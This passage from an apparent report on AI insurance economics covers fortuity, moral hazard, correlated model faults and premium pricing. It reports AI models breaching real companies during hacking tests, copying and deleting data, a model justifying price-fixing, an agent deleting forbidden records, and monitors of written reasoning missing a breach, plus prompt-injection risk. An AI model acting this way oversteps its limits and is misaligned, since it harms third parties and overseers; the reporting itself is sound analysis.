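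By the same reasoning, the logistics firm whose agent deleted customer records suffered a fortuitous loss, because the firm had forbidden the deletion and did not know about it. It doesn't matter here whether an AI system can intend anything, since fortuity concerns the firm's intentions.

The comparison is less favourable to the insurer in other ways. A bookkeeper who steals may go to prison, and the insurer can try to recover the money from her. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so the insurer could pursue only the developer, whose contract probably caps its liability.

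Whether a loss is accidental also depends on what the employer knew beforehand. A retailer with 10,000 staff may know from experience that about five will steal this year. Those thefts are still accidental from the retailer's point of view, because it doesn't know which five. But if it catches a cashier stealing and leaves her at the till, it can hardly call her next theft accidental.

This distinction between the workforce and the individual is harder to draw with AI. If tests show that a model breaks a rule in 3 per cent of cases, the developer cannot remove the copies that break it and keep the rest, because all the copies are the same. As long as nobody can tell which tasks will trigger the behaviour, knowing the 3 per cent figure is still like the retailer's knowledge of its workforce. But a developer that sells the model for a kind of task it knows will trigger the behaviour nearly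 every time is like the retailer with the thieving cashier.

The line should therefore depend on whether the developer could foresee the particular loss, not on whether it had measured a tendency. A rule that withdrew cover for any measured tendency would reward developers for not testing. If a developer hides bad test results from its insurer, the loss may still be a matter of chance, but the premium will be too low. A loss can also be fortuitous for a deployer that never saw the test results, even when it is not fortuitous for the developer.

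### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar incidents involving Meta and Google models.

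In each of Anthropic's cases, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular. One model mistook a real company with a similar name for its target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

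The losses look fortuitous from Anthropic's side. It had asked for an attack, but only on an invented company, and it did not know that the connection was open. It is harder to say whether the losses came from accident or misalignment. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which would make them accidents. By September, it had concluded that misalignment also contributed. The models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. An insurer that covered accidents but excluded misalignment might have accepted a claim in July and disputed it in September, although the damage was the same.

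Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both behaviours. In a simulated business, for example, one model had justified price-fixing after earlier calling it unethical. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed anything this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that contained conflicting signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic therefore knew of a general tendency but not of the circumstances that would turn it into a loss, much like the retailer that expects some theft.

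A repeat would be harder to call bad luck. Anthropic has since rebuilt the situation as a test, in which the worst-performing model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. A loss would still not be certain, because the connection also has to be open. If testers leave it open in one test in 1,000, the chance of a severely harmful action is about one in 1,250 per test. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether someone misconfigures the test, so the insurer would mainly be covering human carelessness.

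In a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Only the model's use of that access was left to chance.

### A deployer's choice with and without insurance

Accidental losses can still be preventable, and insurance affects whether anyone pays to prevent them. Suppose a deployer has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $2 million loss from its AI system, and can reduce that chance to 1 per cent by spending $50,000 a year on staff who check the system's decisions. Its expected yearly loss would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. An uninsured deployer should spend the money, because the $80,000 reduction is more than the checks cost.

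If the deployer has full cover at a flat premium, the insurer gets the $80,000 that the checks save and the deployer gets nothing for the $50,000 it spends on them, so it stops checking. An insurer that expected careful customers and charged $20,000 will lose $80,000 a year on the policy until it raises the premium to $100,000. The deployer is then worse off too, because it pays $100,000 when cover and checks together would cost $70,000 if it could prove that it was careful.

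If the deployer keeps a share k of any loss, the checks save it k × $80,000. This exceeds $50,000 only when k is above 62.5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Deployer's yearly saving from the checks | Worth $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $80,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Deployer keeps 25% of the loss, flat premium | $20,000 | No |
| Deployer keeps 75% of the loss, flat premium | $60,000 | Yes |
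| Full cover, premium equal to expected loss | $80,000 | Yes |
| Deployer keeps 25%, and checks earn a $35,000 discount | $55,000 | Yes |

A deductible works the same way. It would have to exceed $1.25 million to make the checks worthwhile, which would leave less than $750,000 of the loss insured. This calculation may exaggerate the problem, because it assumes the deployer cares only about its average cost. Trout argues that even small deductibles can have a large effect on behaviour, because people do not respond to them in strict proportion to their size.

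Losses that no policy covers also encourage care. If the same failure would also cost the deployer $1.5 million in lost business, the checks save it another $60,000 a year, and it will pay for them even with full cover. For this reason, Trout expects moral hazard to be greater in liability insurance than in first-party insurance. A firm that loses its own records suffers disruption whatever its insurer pays, but a firm that harms strangers may suffer little once its insurer has compensated them.

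### What the insurer cannot see

The arrangements that preserve most of the cover depend on charging careful deployers less, so the insurer has to know which ones are careful. The simplest way to find out is to ask, but a deployer that falsely says it checks its system's decisions saves $50,000 a year. Suppose the insurer investigates after a loss and refuses to pay if it discovers the lie. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing $2 million, the expected cost of lying is $100,000 a year multiplied by the chance of discovery. Honesty is therefore cheaper only if the insurer would discover more than half of such lies.

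An insurer learns very slowly from past claims how careful a deployer is. If half of all deployers are careless, a single claim raises the chance that a deployer is careless from 50 to 83 per cent. But most careless deployers have no claim in a given year, and after ten years without one, the chance that a deployer is careless is still 40 per cent.

Even a claim does not prove that the developer was careless. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* models an insurer that can see the size of a loss but not how much effort the developer made to prevent it. Part of the loss depends on that effort, which in the paper means collecting more training data. The rest comes from the system's inherent unpredictability, which no effort can remove. The insurer chooses a premium and a level of cover, knowing that the developer will then choose whatever effort suits it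 best.

Monitoring is more effective because the insurer observes precautions directly. Trout cites an American study of motor insurance in which drivers could accept monitoring in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and became 30 per cent safer once monitored.

An insurer can check some features of an AI system as easily as it can check a building for sprinklers. Leung and colleagues describe agents that can read private data, take in material from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside. An agent with all three abilities is open to prompt injection by design, because a document from a stranger can contain instructions to send the private data out. They recommend that such systems have controls in place before they are insured. An insurer could require the deployer to remove one of the three abilities.

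Most precautions are harder to verify. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers assess computer security mainly through long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it requires a second proof of identity at login even if it has forgotten some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess. In an Accenture survey they cite, only 20 per cent of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks.

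Hidden information also affects who buys insurance. Suppose an insurer cannot tell careful deployers from careless ones and charges both the average expected loss, $60,000. If a careful deployer has an expected loss of $20,000 and will pay at most $40,000 for cover, it won't buy. Only careless deployers remain, so the premium rises to their expected loss, $100,000. Careful deployers go uninsured, although each would have paid twice its expected loss.

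Adverse selection may not go this far. Buyers can exploit hidden information only if they have it, and many firms do not know how risky their AI systems are or even where their staff use them. Trout also points to markets where lower-risk people buy more insurance, because anxious people both take more care and want more cover. He notes that nobody has established whether firms behave like this. If they do, developers who worry less about catastrophe would be less likely to insure against it.

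### Whose care prevents the loss

Discounts for careful policyholders help only if the policyholder can prevent the loss. The deployer can usually prevent accidents, because it decides what to use the system for, whether a person checks the results and how much money the system can commit. An insurer can ask about all of this, and a bank that lets a chatbot only answer questions should pay less than one that also lets it approve loans.

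For misalignment, the deployer can limit what an agent can access, but only the developer can change how the model behaves. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on training that reduces the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 5 to 4 per cent at each of 1,000 deployers. The training would prevent $20 million of expected losses a year. If the developer's contracts cap what it owes each deployer at $60,000, as in the logistics firm's case, the developer would save only $600,000 a year.

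An insurer covering 400 of the deployers would save $8 million, so it could pay for the training itself and still gain. An insurer covering 150 would save only $3 million. Even the larger insurer might hesitate, because its competitors would benefit without paying. Trout finds that insurers do more to reduce losses when one insurer covers most of a market, because that insurer keeps most of the benefit.

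Developers have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers. A company that eliminated hallucinations would win a lot of business, so Trout thinks insurers can add little there. He expects insurers to matter more for rare disasters that would mostly hurt third parties, because those people can't respond by switching to a competitor.

Even a careful developer may not know how well its precautions work. Anthropic tested its monitoring on the break-ins and found that new systems that block actions as they happen would have reliably caught them. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. An insurer that gave a discount for those monitors would have overestimated their value.

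Misuse losses depend largely on outsiders, whom the insurer cannot reward for restraint and whom insurance may even attract. Kidnappers may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay, and criminals who lock a company's files may demand whatever its policy covers. Trout reports anecdotal evidence that banning kidnap insurance reduced kidnapping in some places, and that where it is legal, insurers have worked hard to avoid encouraging the crime, which is easier because only a few of them sell it. Cover for deepfake fraud could create the same problem if criminals learned which companies had it. Better defences at one company may also just send criminals to another.

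### Developers that are judgment-proof or racing

An uninsured firm is not always more careful than an insured one. Suppose the deployer in the earlier example has assets of only $500,000 and would owe the $2 million to strangers. It can lose at most $500,000, so the checks save it only about $20,000 a year, and it will not spend $50,000 on them even without insurance.

Insurance can make this judgment-proof firm more careful. If the law required it to buy full cover at a premium that matched its risk, the checks would save it $80,000 in premiums, so it would pay for them. A flat premium would not make it more careful, but its victims would still be compensated. The firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that firms with few assets took less care and that compulsory insurance can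 help.

Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, asked which AI developers are in this position. He assumed that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and used finances from mid-2025. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much but many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. He thought Anthropic might be an exception among the start-ups because it might raise more money. By October 2026, Anthropic's funds were more than six times that amount.

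Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the main problem, and was surprised to find that competition between developers probably matters more. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. Developers believe that the first to build much more capable AI will gain an enormous advantage. A start-up that is losing money may also fear falling behind more than a rare lawsuit. Much safety research also helps competitors, so each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

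An insurer does not care which developer wins the AI race and, unlike a start-up, must hold capital against rare disasters. European rules, for example, require enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence. Trout therefore expects an insurer with a large sum at stake to investigate dangers that a developer would neglect.

But a premium alone may not slow developers who are racing each other. Suppose a developer can halve a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $500 million in lost sales. The catastrophe would do $200 billion of harm, so the delay would reduce expected harm by $1 billion. If the developer has $20 billion of cover and nothing else to lose, an insurer that charges only the expected loss can cut the premium by just $100 million in return for the delay, and the developer will release the model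 on time. The insurer would have to charge more than five times the expected loss for the discount to exceed the lost sales.

Trout acknowledges that premiums equal to the expected loss would leave competitors with the same trade-offs as before. He relies instead on other measures by insurers, such as funding safety research, setting minimum standards and refusing to insure developers that do not meet them. Refusal is a threat only if the developer needs the policy, so he favours compulsory cover for catastrophes and would not let developers meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

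For refusal to encourage care, the developer must also have a way to regain cover. CSIS describes American insurance as currently "regulating by withdrawal", meaning that insurers exclude AI instead of setting standards. If a firm cannot get cover no matter how careful it is, the refusal gives it no new reason to be careful.

The evidence for Trout's view comes from other industries. He cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased the pollution and at best reduced it slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced the harm. People in the insurance industry also told him that insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Specialist AI policies have limits of at most about $50 million, so insurers have not yet had as much at stake in AI as his argument requires.

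### What happened in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers are more likely to repeat the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding that market. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward companies for adopting them. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the market grew but did little to improve security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, which is close to the flat premium in the deployer example.

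Competition contributed to this. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many insurers kept their questionnaires because more intrusive inspections might drive customers to competitors. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many companies' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same difficulties with generative AI and agents, but not with driverless cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to provide good data.

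Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain precautions, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press likewise credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. This is good evidence that insurers can spread a simple precaution once they agree it works. They have no equivalent precaution for AI agents yet, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on AI safety beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

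Trout also argues that crude premiums still do some good, because a company that uses AI more pays more. Suppose an agent causes 2 cents of expected loss per task at a careful deployer and 10 cents at a careless one, and the insurer charges both 6 cents per task. A careless deployer that earns 5 cents per task before insurance will stop, which prevents harm. One that earns 8 cents will continue, even though each task does more harm than it earns. A careful deployer that earns 5 cents will also stop, even though its tasks were worth doing. The premium reduces AI use but gives neither deployer a reason to be more careful.

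The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because they mostly have different policyholders in mind. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence concerns a market with many ordinary companies, where a thorough inspection can cost more than it saves. Their evidence applies well to deployers that buy modest cover against accidents. Trout's case is strongest for a few developers with very large policies, because an inspection costs little compared with the possible claim. He agrees that broad, compulsory cover with low limits would achieve little.

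Both sides also accept that insurers sometimes reduce what policyholders owe without reducing the harm. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by the insurer have kept investigators from recording or sharing what went wrong, so that claimants could not use it in court. Suppose such lawyers cost the deployer's insurer $10,000 a year and halve the average payment to $1 million. The expected yearly cost, including the lawyers, falls from $100,000 to $60,000. Checking the system's decisions instead would lower it only to $70,000, including the cost of the checks. With the lawyers already in place, adding the checks would save $40,000 but cost $50,000, so nobody would pay for them.

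Disclosure rules make hiding evidence of carelessness a less effective legal tactic. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore welcome California's 2025 AI transparency law, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and Trout calls it a step in the right direction. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) adds that better disclosure could help insurers price and manage a wider range of AI risks. For catastrophes, Trout would go further and make developers liable even without proof of negligence. Lawyers would then gain much less by hiding such evidence, and preventing the harm would more often be the cheaper way to reduce claims.

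## Can a premium cover the risk and still find buyers?

An insurer can afford to cover a correlated or poorly understood risk if it charges enough, but buyers may then refuse to pay. Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, calls a risk uninsurable when no trade would leave both the insurer and the buyer better off. For a risk to be insurable, the lowest price the insurer will accept must be below the highest price the buyer will pay. By this test, the same AI loss can be insurable for a bank and uninsurable for a start-up.

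### The insurer's lowest price and the buyer's highest

The premium has to cover the expected loss and the insurer's expenses, such as selling policies and checking claims. The insurer also needs capital, which is money from investors that pays claims in a bad year, and the investors want a yearly return for putting it at risk. An insurer that doesn't know the probability of a loss will usually add a charge for that as well. If expenses take a share e of the premium, the lowest acceptable premium is

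(expected loss + cost of capital + charge for uncertainty) / (1 − e)

Gollier puts costs of this kind at up to 30 per cent of the premium in lines such as car insurance, compared with 2 or 3 per cent in financial markets, because insurers have to examine individual customers and claims. He expects the cost per claim to rise in a catastrophe because thousands of claims arrive together, the insurer has too few staff to check them all, and policyholders who realise this may exaggerate their losses. A fault in a widely used AI model could have the same effect.

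A buyer will pay at most its own expected loss plus some extra amount for certainty. That extra amount grows roughly with the square of the possible loss, while the insurer's expenses grow only in proportion to it. Suppose a firm has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and will pay up to $20,000 for cover, which is $10,000 above its expected loss. The same firm would pay only about $1,100 to cover a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000, which is $100 above its expected loss. An insurer that must charge 40 per cent more than the expected loss can sell the larger policy for $14,000 but not the smaller one for $1,400. Gollier concludes that expenses alone do not explain well why large risks go uninsured.

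### Pricing 10,000 policies

The earlier portfolio of 10,000 policies illustrates how correlation affects the price. Each policy has a $1 million limit and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a full claim. Assume that the insurer knows these probabilities and that capital costs 10 per cent a year on top of what it earns in safe investments.

If the losses are independent, the expected loss is $10,000 per policy, and the insurer needs $30 million in capital to cover three standard deviations, or about 30 claims. That capital costs $3 million a year, or $300 per policy, so the premium before expenses is $10,300.

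The shared model fault from the same examples gives 3,000 policyholders a 1 per cent yearly chance of all claiming at once. It raises the expected loss to $12,970 per policy, and a year with the fault costs about $3.07 billion. Premiums meant for claims cover $130 million of that, so the insurer needs about $2.94 billion in capital to survive. Holding that capital costs $294 million a year, or $29,400 per policy, which brings the premium before expenses to about $42,400. The expected loss rises by only 30 per cent, but the premium quadruples, and more than two-thirds of it pays for capital.

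If expenses take 30 per cent of the premium, the two prices become $14,700 and $60,500. The firm that would pay up to $20,000 would buy at the first price. A firm that uses the shared model has a yearly chance of a loss of about 2 per cent, so it would pay more, but only up to about $40,000, and even it would refuse the second price.

Charging every firm the same premium would also drive away the other 7,000 firms, which do not use the model and have an expected loss of only $10,000 each. A competitor that insured only those firms could charge them about $10,300 before expenses. The firms that use the model would then have to pay for all the capital, and their premium would rise to about $118,000 before expenses, or 12 per cent of the limit.

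### Ways to lower the price

Reducing every limit to $250,000 divides the premium by four, but each dollar of cover costs as much as before and the firm bears $750,000 of a $1 million loss. The insurer can save more by reducing only the cover for the shared fault. If it still pays up to $1 million for ordinary losses but at most $100,000 to each firm affected by the fault, its worst year costs about $370 million and the premium falls to $12,940 before expenses. But the firms then bear nine-tenths of the loss from a fault, and the insurer must be able to tell such losses from ordinary ones.

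The insurer could also pay a reinsurer to cover claims above $500 million in a year. This saves nothing if the reinsurer has to set aside capital for all of the remaining $2.57 billion. But the reinsurer also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, which seldom happen in the same year as a model fault, so the same capital can back several risks. If it needs to add only a quarter of the $2.57 billion in capital, the premium falls to about $23,400. The saving would mostly disappear if the reinsurer had sold the same protection to four other insurers whose customers used the model, because one fault would trigger all five contracts.

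| Arrangement | Expected loss per policy | Cost of capital | Premium before expenses | Premium with expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $10,000 | $300 | $10,300 | $14,700 |
| Shared model fault | $12,970 | $29,400 | $42,370 | $60,500 |
| Same, with all limits at $250,000 | $3,240 | $7,350 | $10,590 | $15,100 |
| Same, with $1m limits but $100,000 for the fault | $10,270 | $2,670 | $12,940 | $18,500 |
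| Same, with $1m limits and a reinsurer above $500m | $12,970 | $10,390 | $23,360 | $33,400 |

Accepting fewer users of the model also works well. If only 300 of the 10,000 policyholders used it, the premium before expenses would be about $13,200. The other 2,700 users would have to find cover elsewhere, which is possible only if enough insurers will take a few hundred each.

The premium also depends on the return investors require. If capital cost 5 per cent a year instead of 10, the premium with the shared fault would fall from $42,400 to about $27,700. Gollier argues that capital for catastrophes is too expensive because too few people share the risk. Many people own no shares, and he cites research from the 1990s in which American investors held about 94 per cent of their financial assets in American securities. The compensation an investor wants rises with the square of the risk borne,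 so spreading a loss over twice as many similar investors would halve the total compensation.

An insurer can also make the premium look affordable by holding too little capital. The European rule requires enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.5 per cent confidence, so an insurer must hold capital for a fault with a 1 per cent yearly chance. If the chance were 0.4 per cent, the insurer could meet the rule without holding any capital for the fault, and could charge about $11,500 before expenses. If the fault then occurred, the insurer would go bankrupt and leave most claims unpaid.

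### What insurers charge for not knowing the probability

All these prices are for an insurer that knows the probabilities. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, measured how much more insurance professionals charge when they don't know them. They surveyed actuaries, who calculate prices from data; underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what premium; and underwriters at reinsurers.

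Of 1,165 American actuaries who received a questionnaire, 463 gave valid answers. One scenario concerned a warranty on 100,000 computer components, each costing $100 to repair. The probability of failure was either well established or ambiguous, and the components failed either independently or all together. The table gives the median premium as a multiple of the expected loss.

| Probability of failure | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | All together, known | All together, ambiguous |
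|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

At a probability of 1 per cent, correlation alone barely changed the median premium and ambiguity alone roughly doubled it, but the two together multiplied it about tenfold. This is bad news for cover against faults in shared AI models, where the risks are both correlated and ambiguous. Each median comes from only 14 to 22 answers, so the multiples are rough. The six actuaries who refused to insure the risks at all had all received ambiguous versions.

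The underwriters priced a risk just like the one in the portfolio, a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Kunreuther and colleagues wrote to 190 insurers and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. For an unnamed danger, the average answer implied a premium of about $15,900 when the probability and the loss were known. The premium rose to $24,400 when experts disagreed about the probability, and to $27,000 when the loss could also be anything from zero to $2 million. For a leaking underground storage tank, the same two uncertainties together raised the premium from $17,500 to $32,300.

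Disagreement about the probability therefore added about $8,500 for the unnamed danger. Adding this to the $10,300 premium for independent losses would give $18,800, or about $26,900 with expenses. The cost of capital can explain little of the $8,500. If the true yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, an insurer with 10,000 policies needs about $87 million in capital instead of $30 million, and the extra capital costs less than $600 per policy. The underwriters may have imagined a much wider range of probabilities, since the question didn't give one.

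Insurers' own practices may also inflate the premium. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that managers are cautious because a failed insurer can ruin their careers, and they can't spread that risk as shareholders can. Several people may also each add a margin for the same uncertainty. One actuary multiplied an expected loss of $35,000 by a "conf factor" of 1.25 to get $43,750. An underwriter who didn't know this and added another 25% would charge about $54,700. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend that actuaries tell underwriters what they have added, which would be an easy way to make AI cover cheaper.

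Only 123 of the 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters who received a questionnaire gave valid answers. For a defective batch of products with a 0.5 per cent chance of a loss, the average answer implied a premium of 1.7 times the expected loss when the probability and size of the loss were known, and 3.4 times when both were uncertain. In the follow-up interviews, which are more useful, reinsurers said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that an important fact was missing or could not judge how good the information was.

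Some AI risks are the kind that reinsurers refuse to cover. In a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them and the public tests have become too easy. Insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". If developers disclosed more, some risks that are now refused might therefore be covered at a high price, even if experts still disagreed about the danger.

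The surveys are more than thirty years old, and respondents who quoted a high price did not lose customers to competitors. Real competition can push prices down. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win customers and collect claims data. This can work for policies with small limits, because a mistake costs little, but insurers facing a new catastrophic risk tend to leave the market.

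### Current prices

Insurers often express a price as a share of the policy limit, which makes very different policies comparable. Trout gives typical price ranges for cyber insurance and for technology liability insurance, which pays when a technology company's mistake costs a customer money. Insurers also told him roughly what they might charge AI developers for catastrophic cover.

| Cover | Yearly premium as share of limit | Premium per $1m of cover |
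|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $500–5,000 |
| Technology liability | 0.3–3% | $3,000–30,000 |
| Portfolio example, independent losses | 1.5% | $14,700 |
| Portfolio example, shared model fault | 6% | $60,500 |
| Catastrophic AI cover, as suggested to Trout | 6–10% | $60,000–100,000 |

Insurance for large and complex cyber risks occasionally costs ten times the usual range. If losses were independent, the premium would be normal for technology liability, even after the underwriters' $8,500 charge for uncertainty raised it to 2.7 per cent of the limit. The shared fault raises the price to the level suggested for catastrophes. The example's probabilities are invented, so it does not confirm the insurers' figures, but it shows that insurers could charge this much without expecting frequent disasters. At 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year, premiums would add up to the full limit in 10 to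 17 years, although the yearly chance of a fault in the example is only 1 per cent.

The suggested prices apply to limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects that insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million. A policy of that size would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, which the largest developers could easily pay. Insurers sell bigger policies for other risks, including airlines and nuclear operators, and Trout puts the largest in the low billions. The obstacle for AI is therefore more likely to be insurers' unwillingness to commit capital to this risk than a lack of money. However, his figures come from conversations, so the prices are not firm offers.

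Small businesses are a more promising market. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell has announced a separate liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Cowbell evidently believes it can price the risk from such agents when ordinary businesses deploy them.

### What businesses say they would pay

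The best evidence on demand is a survey for the Geneva Association's report. In February 2025, Jia and colleagues polled 600 business insurance customers online, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90 per cent said they needed cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it.

Larger firms were more willing to pay extra. Over 70 per cent of firms with more than 50 employees would pay at least 10 per cent more, compared with less than 40 per cent of the smallest firms, with up to 20 employees. American and Chinese firms were the most willing to pay, and technology companies were more willing than companies in other industries. Over half of all respondents wanted cover for cybersecurity risks, and more than 40 per cent saw a place for separate AI policies.

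Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution in interpreting it. Respondents had to use generative AI at work, have bought or renewed business insurance in the past three years, and make or influence their firm's insurance decisions. The survey therefore left out firms that avoid AI or go without insurance. Respondents who only influence insurance decisions may also not control the budget.

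The question about price did not specify a coverage limit, so the answers also provide little evidence of whether insurers could meet the demand. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance and will pay 10 per cent more has $10,000 for AI cover. In the portfolio example, that buys a limit of about $680,000 at the price for independent losses, but only about $165,000 at the price with the shared fault. The firm might be happy with the first policy but decide the second is not worth buying.

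Many firms may also see no need for a new policy, since more than 60 per cent of the medium and large firms believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI. They might pay more to keep that cover if an insurer threatened to remove it, but until then a separate policy would seem to duplicate it. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, Snape (2026) reports a similar view from Neil Kessler, head of the insurance firm CRC Specialty, who thinks businesses recognise the danger but expects harder conversations about possible losses and insurance budgets.

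In the survey, demand was higher among firms that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures, so these firms are likely to buy first. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand. Firms apparently want protection from large losses and are content to bear small ones, as the theory predicts. But Jia and colleagues also see the higher demand among heavy users and firms with severe past failures as a possible sign of adverse selection.

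### Which losses have a workable price

Accident losses at deployers are the easiest to cover at a price buyers will accept. For a narrow, well-tested task, a premium of 1.5 to 3 per cent of the limit is probably enough, and many firms already pay that much for technology liability. Such prices should be feasible for limits up to the $25 million to $50 million that specialist insurers offer, provided the insurer either pays much less for losses from a fault in a shared model or covers few firms that depend on any one model.

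Cover for misuse losses can be priced similarly when the criminal has to deceive each victim separately, as in the Arup fraud. Cover for an attack that works on every user of a model needs the same restrictions as cover for a shared fault, and the insurer has to charge extra because it cannot know how many attacks to expect. For misalignment, a deployer that strictly limits what its agents can access may find modest cover at a price it can accept. A developer seeking a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would have to pay 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, and would probably find no insurer for much more than $500 million.

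Affordability depends mostly on the other four conditions. Correlation and a large maximum loss increase the cost of capital, an unknown probability adds a charge for uncertainty, and moral hazard raises the expected loss. A risk that fails one condition can still have an acceptable price. Gollier points out that insurers covered the new Ariane 5 rocket when no data on its failures existed.

Affordability is still a separate condition, because a risk can satisfy the other four and find no buyer. The clearest case is a judgment-proof firm, which could owe more in damages than it can pay. If a start-up with $10 million in assets has a 1 per cent yearly chance of owing strangers $500 million, full cover would cost at least $5 million a year. Without cover, its owners can lose only the $10 million, so their expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the premium is at least fifty times that.

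## Which AI losses do insurers cover and exclude in practice?

If insurers followed the five conditions closely, they would insure deployers against isolated accidents and victims against misuse, but avoid covering faults in shared models and catastrophes at developers. The specialist policies on sale in 2026 roughly fit this pattern. The exclusions insurers are adding to ordinary policies fit it much less well, because they exclude small accidents as well as large ones.

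A policy can explicitly cover an AI loss (affirmative cover), explicitly exclude it, or not mention AI at all. In the third case the insurer has silent exposure, meaning that it may have to pay for a loss it never priced. Until recently, most AI losses fell into this third group. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), general liability, professional and cyber policies covered them because the wording did not exclude them.

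### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. For each one, three people independently judged from public material whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no position. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious answer when doubt remained. They found no position in 969 combinations. The other 461 divide as follows.

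| Position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The study's main weakness is that it records what insurers say publicly, not what their contracts promise or which claims they have paid. If a product page mentioned hallucination, the coders counted hallucination as covered, although the contract might define the word narrowly. Leung and colleagues therefore call the affirmative share an upper bound. The share also depends heavily on a few sellers, with AIUC's policy and the AI clause in Coalition's cyber insurance accounting for 85 of the 243 affirmative results. If both contracts proved unclear on all of those threats, the affirmative share would fall to 34 per cent and the silent share would rise to 46 per cent.

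The excluded share is probably too low. The coders counted only what the published wording directly captures, so they judged that the American industry's standard exclusions remove only three threats, compared with 39 for a broader exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley. If courts read the standard wording as broadly as Berkley's, exclusions would make up about 26 per cent of the positions and affirmative cover slightly less than half.

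Each product also has the same weight, so a new policy with few buyers counts as much as standard cyber insurance. The percentages describe the range of products on offer but give little indication of what share of AI losses insurers would pay.

CSIS reproduces a gloomier table from the Geneva Association's report, based on earlier work by the broker Aon. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight common lines of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the lack of cover, because a risk normally belongs to only one or two lines. Even if each risk had full cover under exactly one line, 98 combinations would still count as excluded. CSIS also observes that some of the risks have no cover under any line, which is more worrying.

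### The perils sorted by cause

Leung and colleagues also scored eight perils against their six criteria. The table shows seven of them, with the kind of loss added. The eighth, dependence on a few model providers, failed on independence, maximum loss and affordability.

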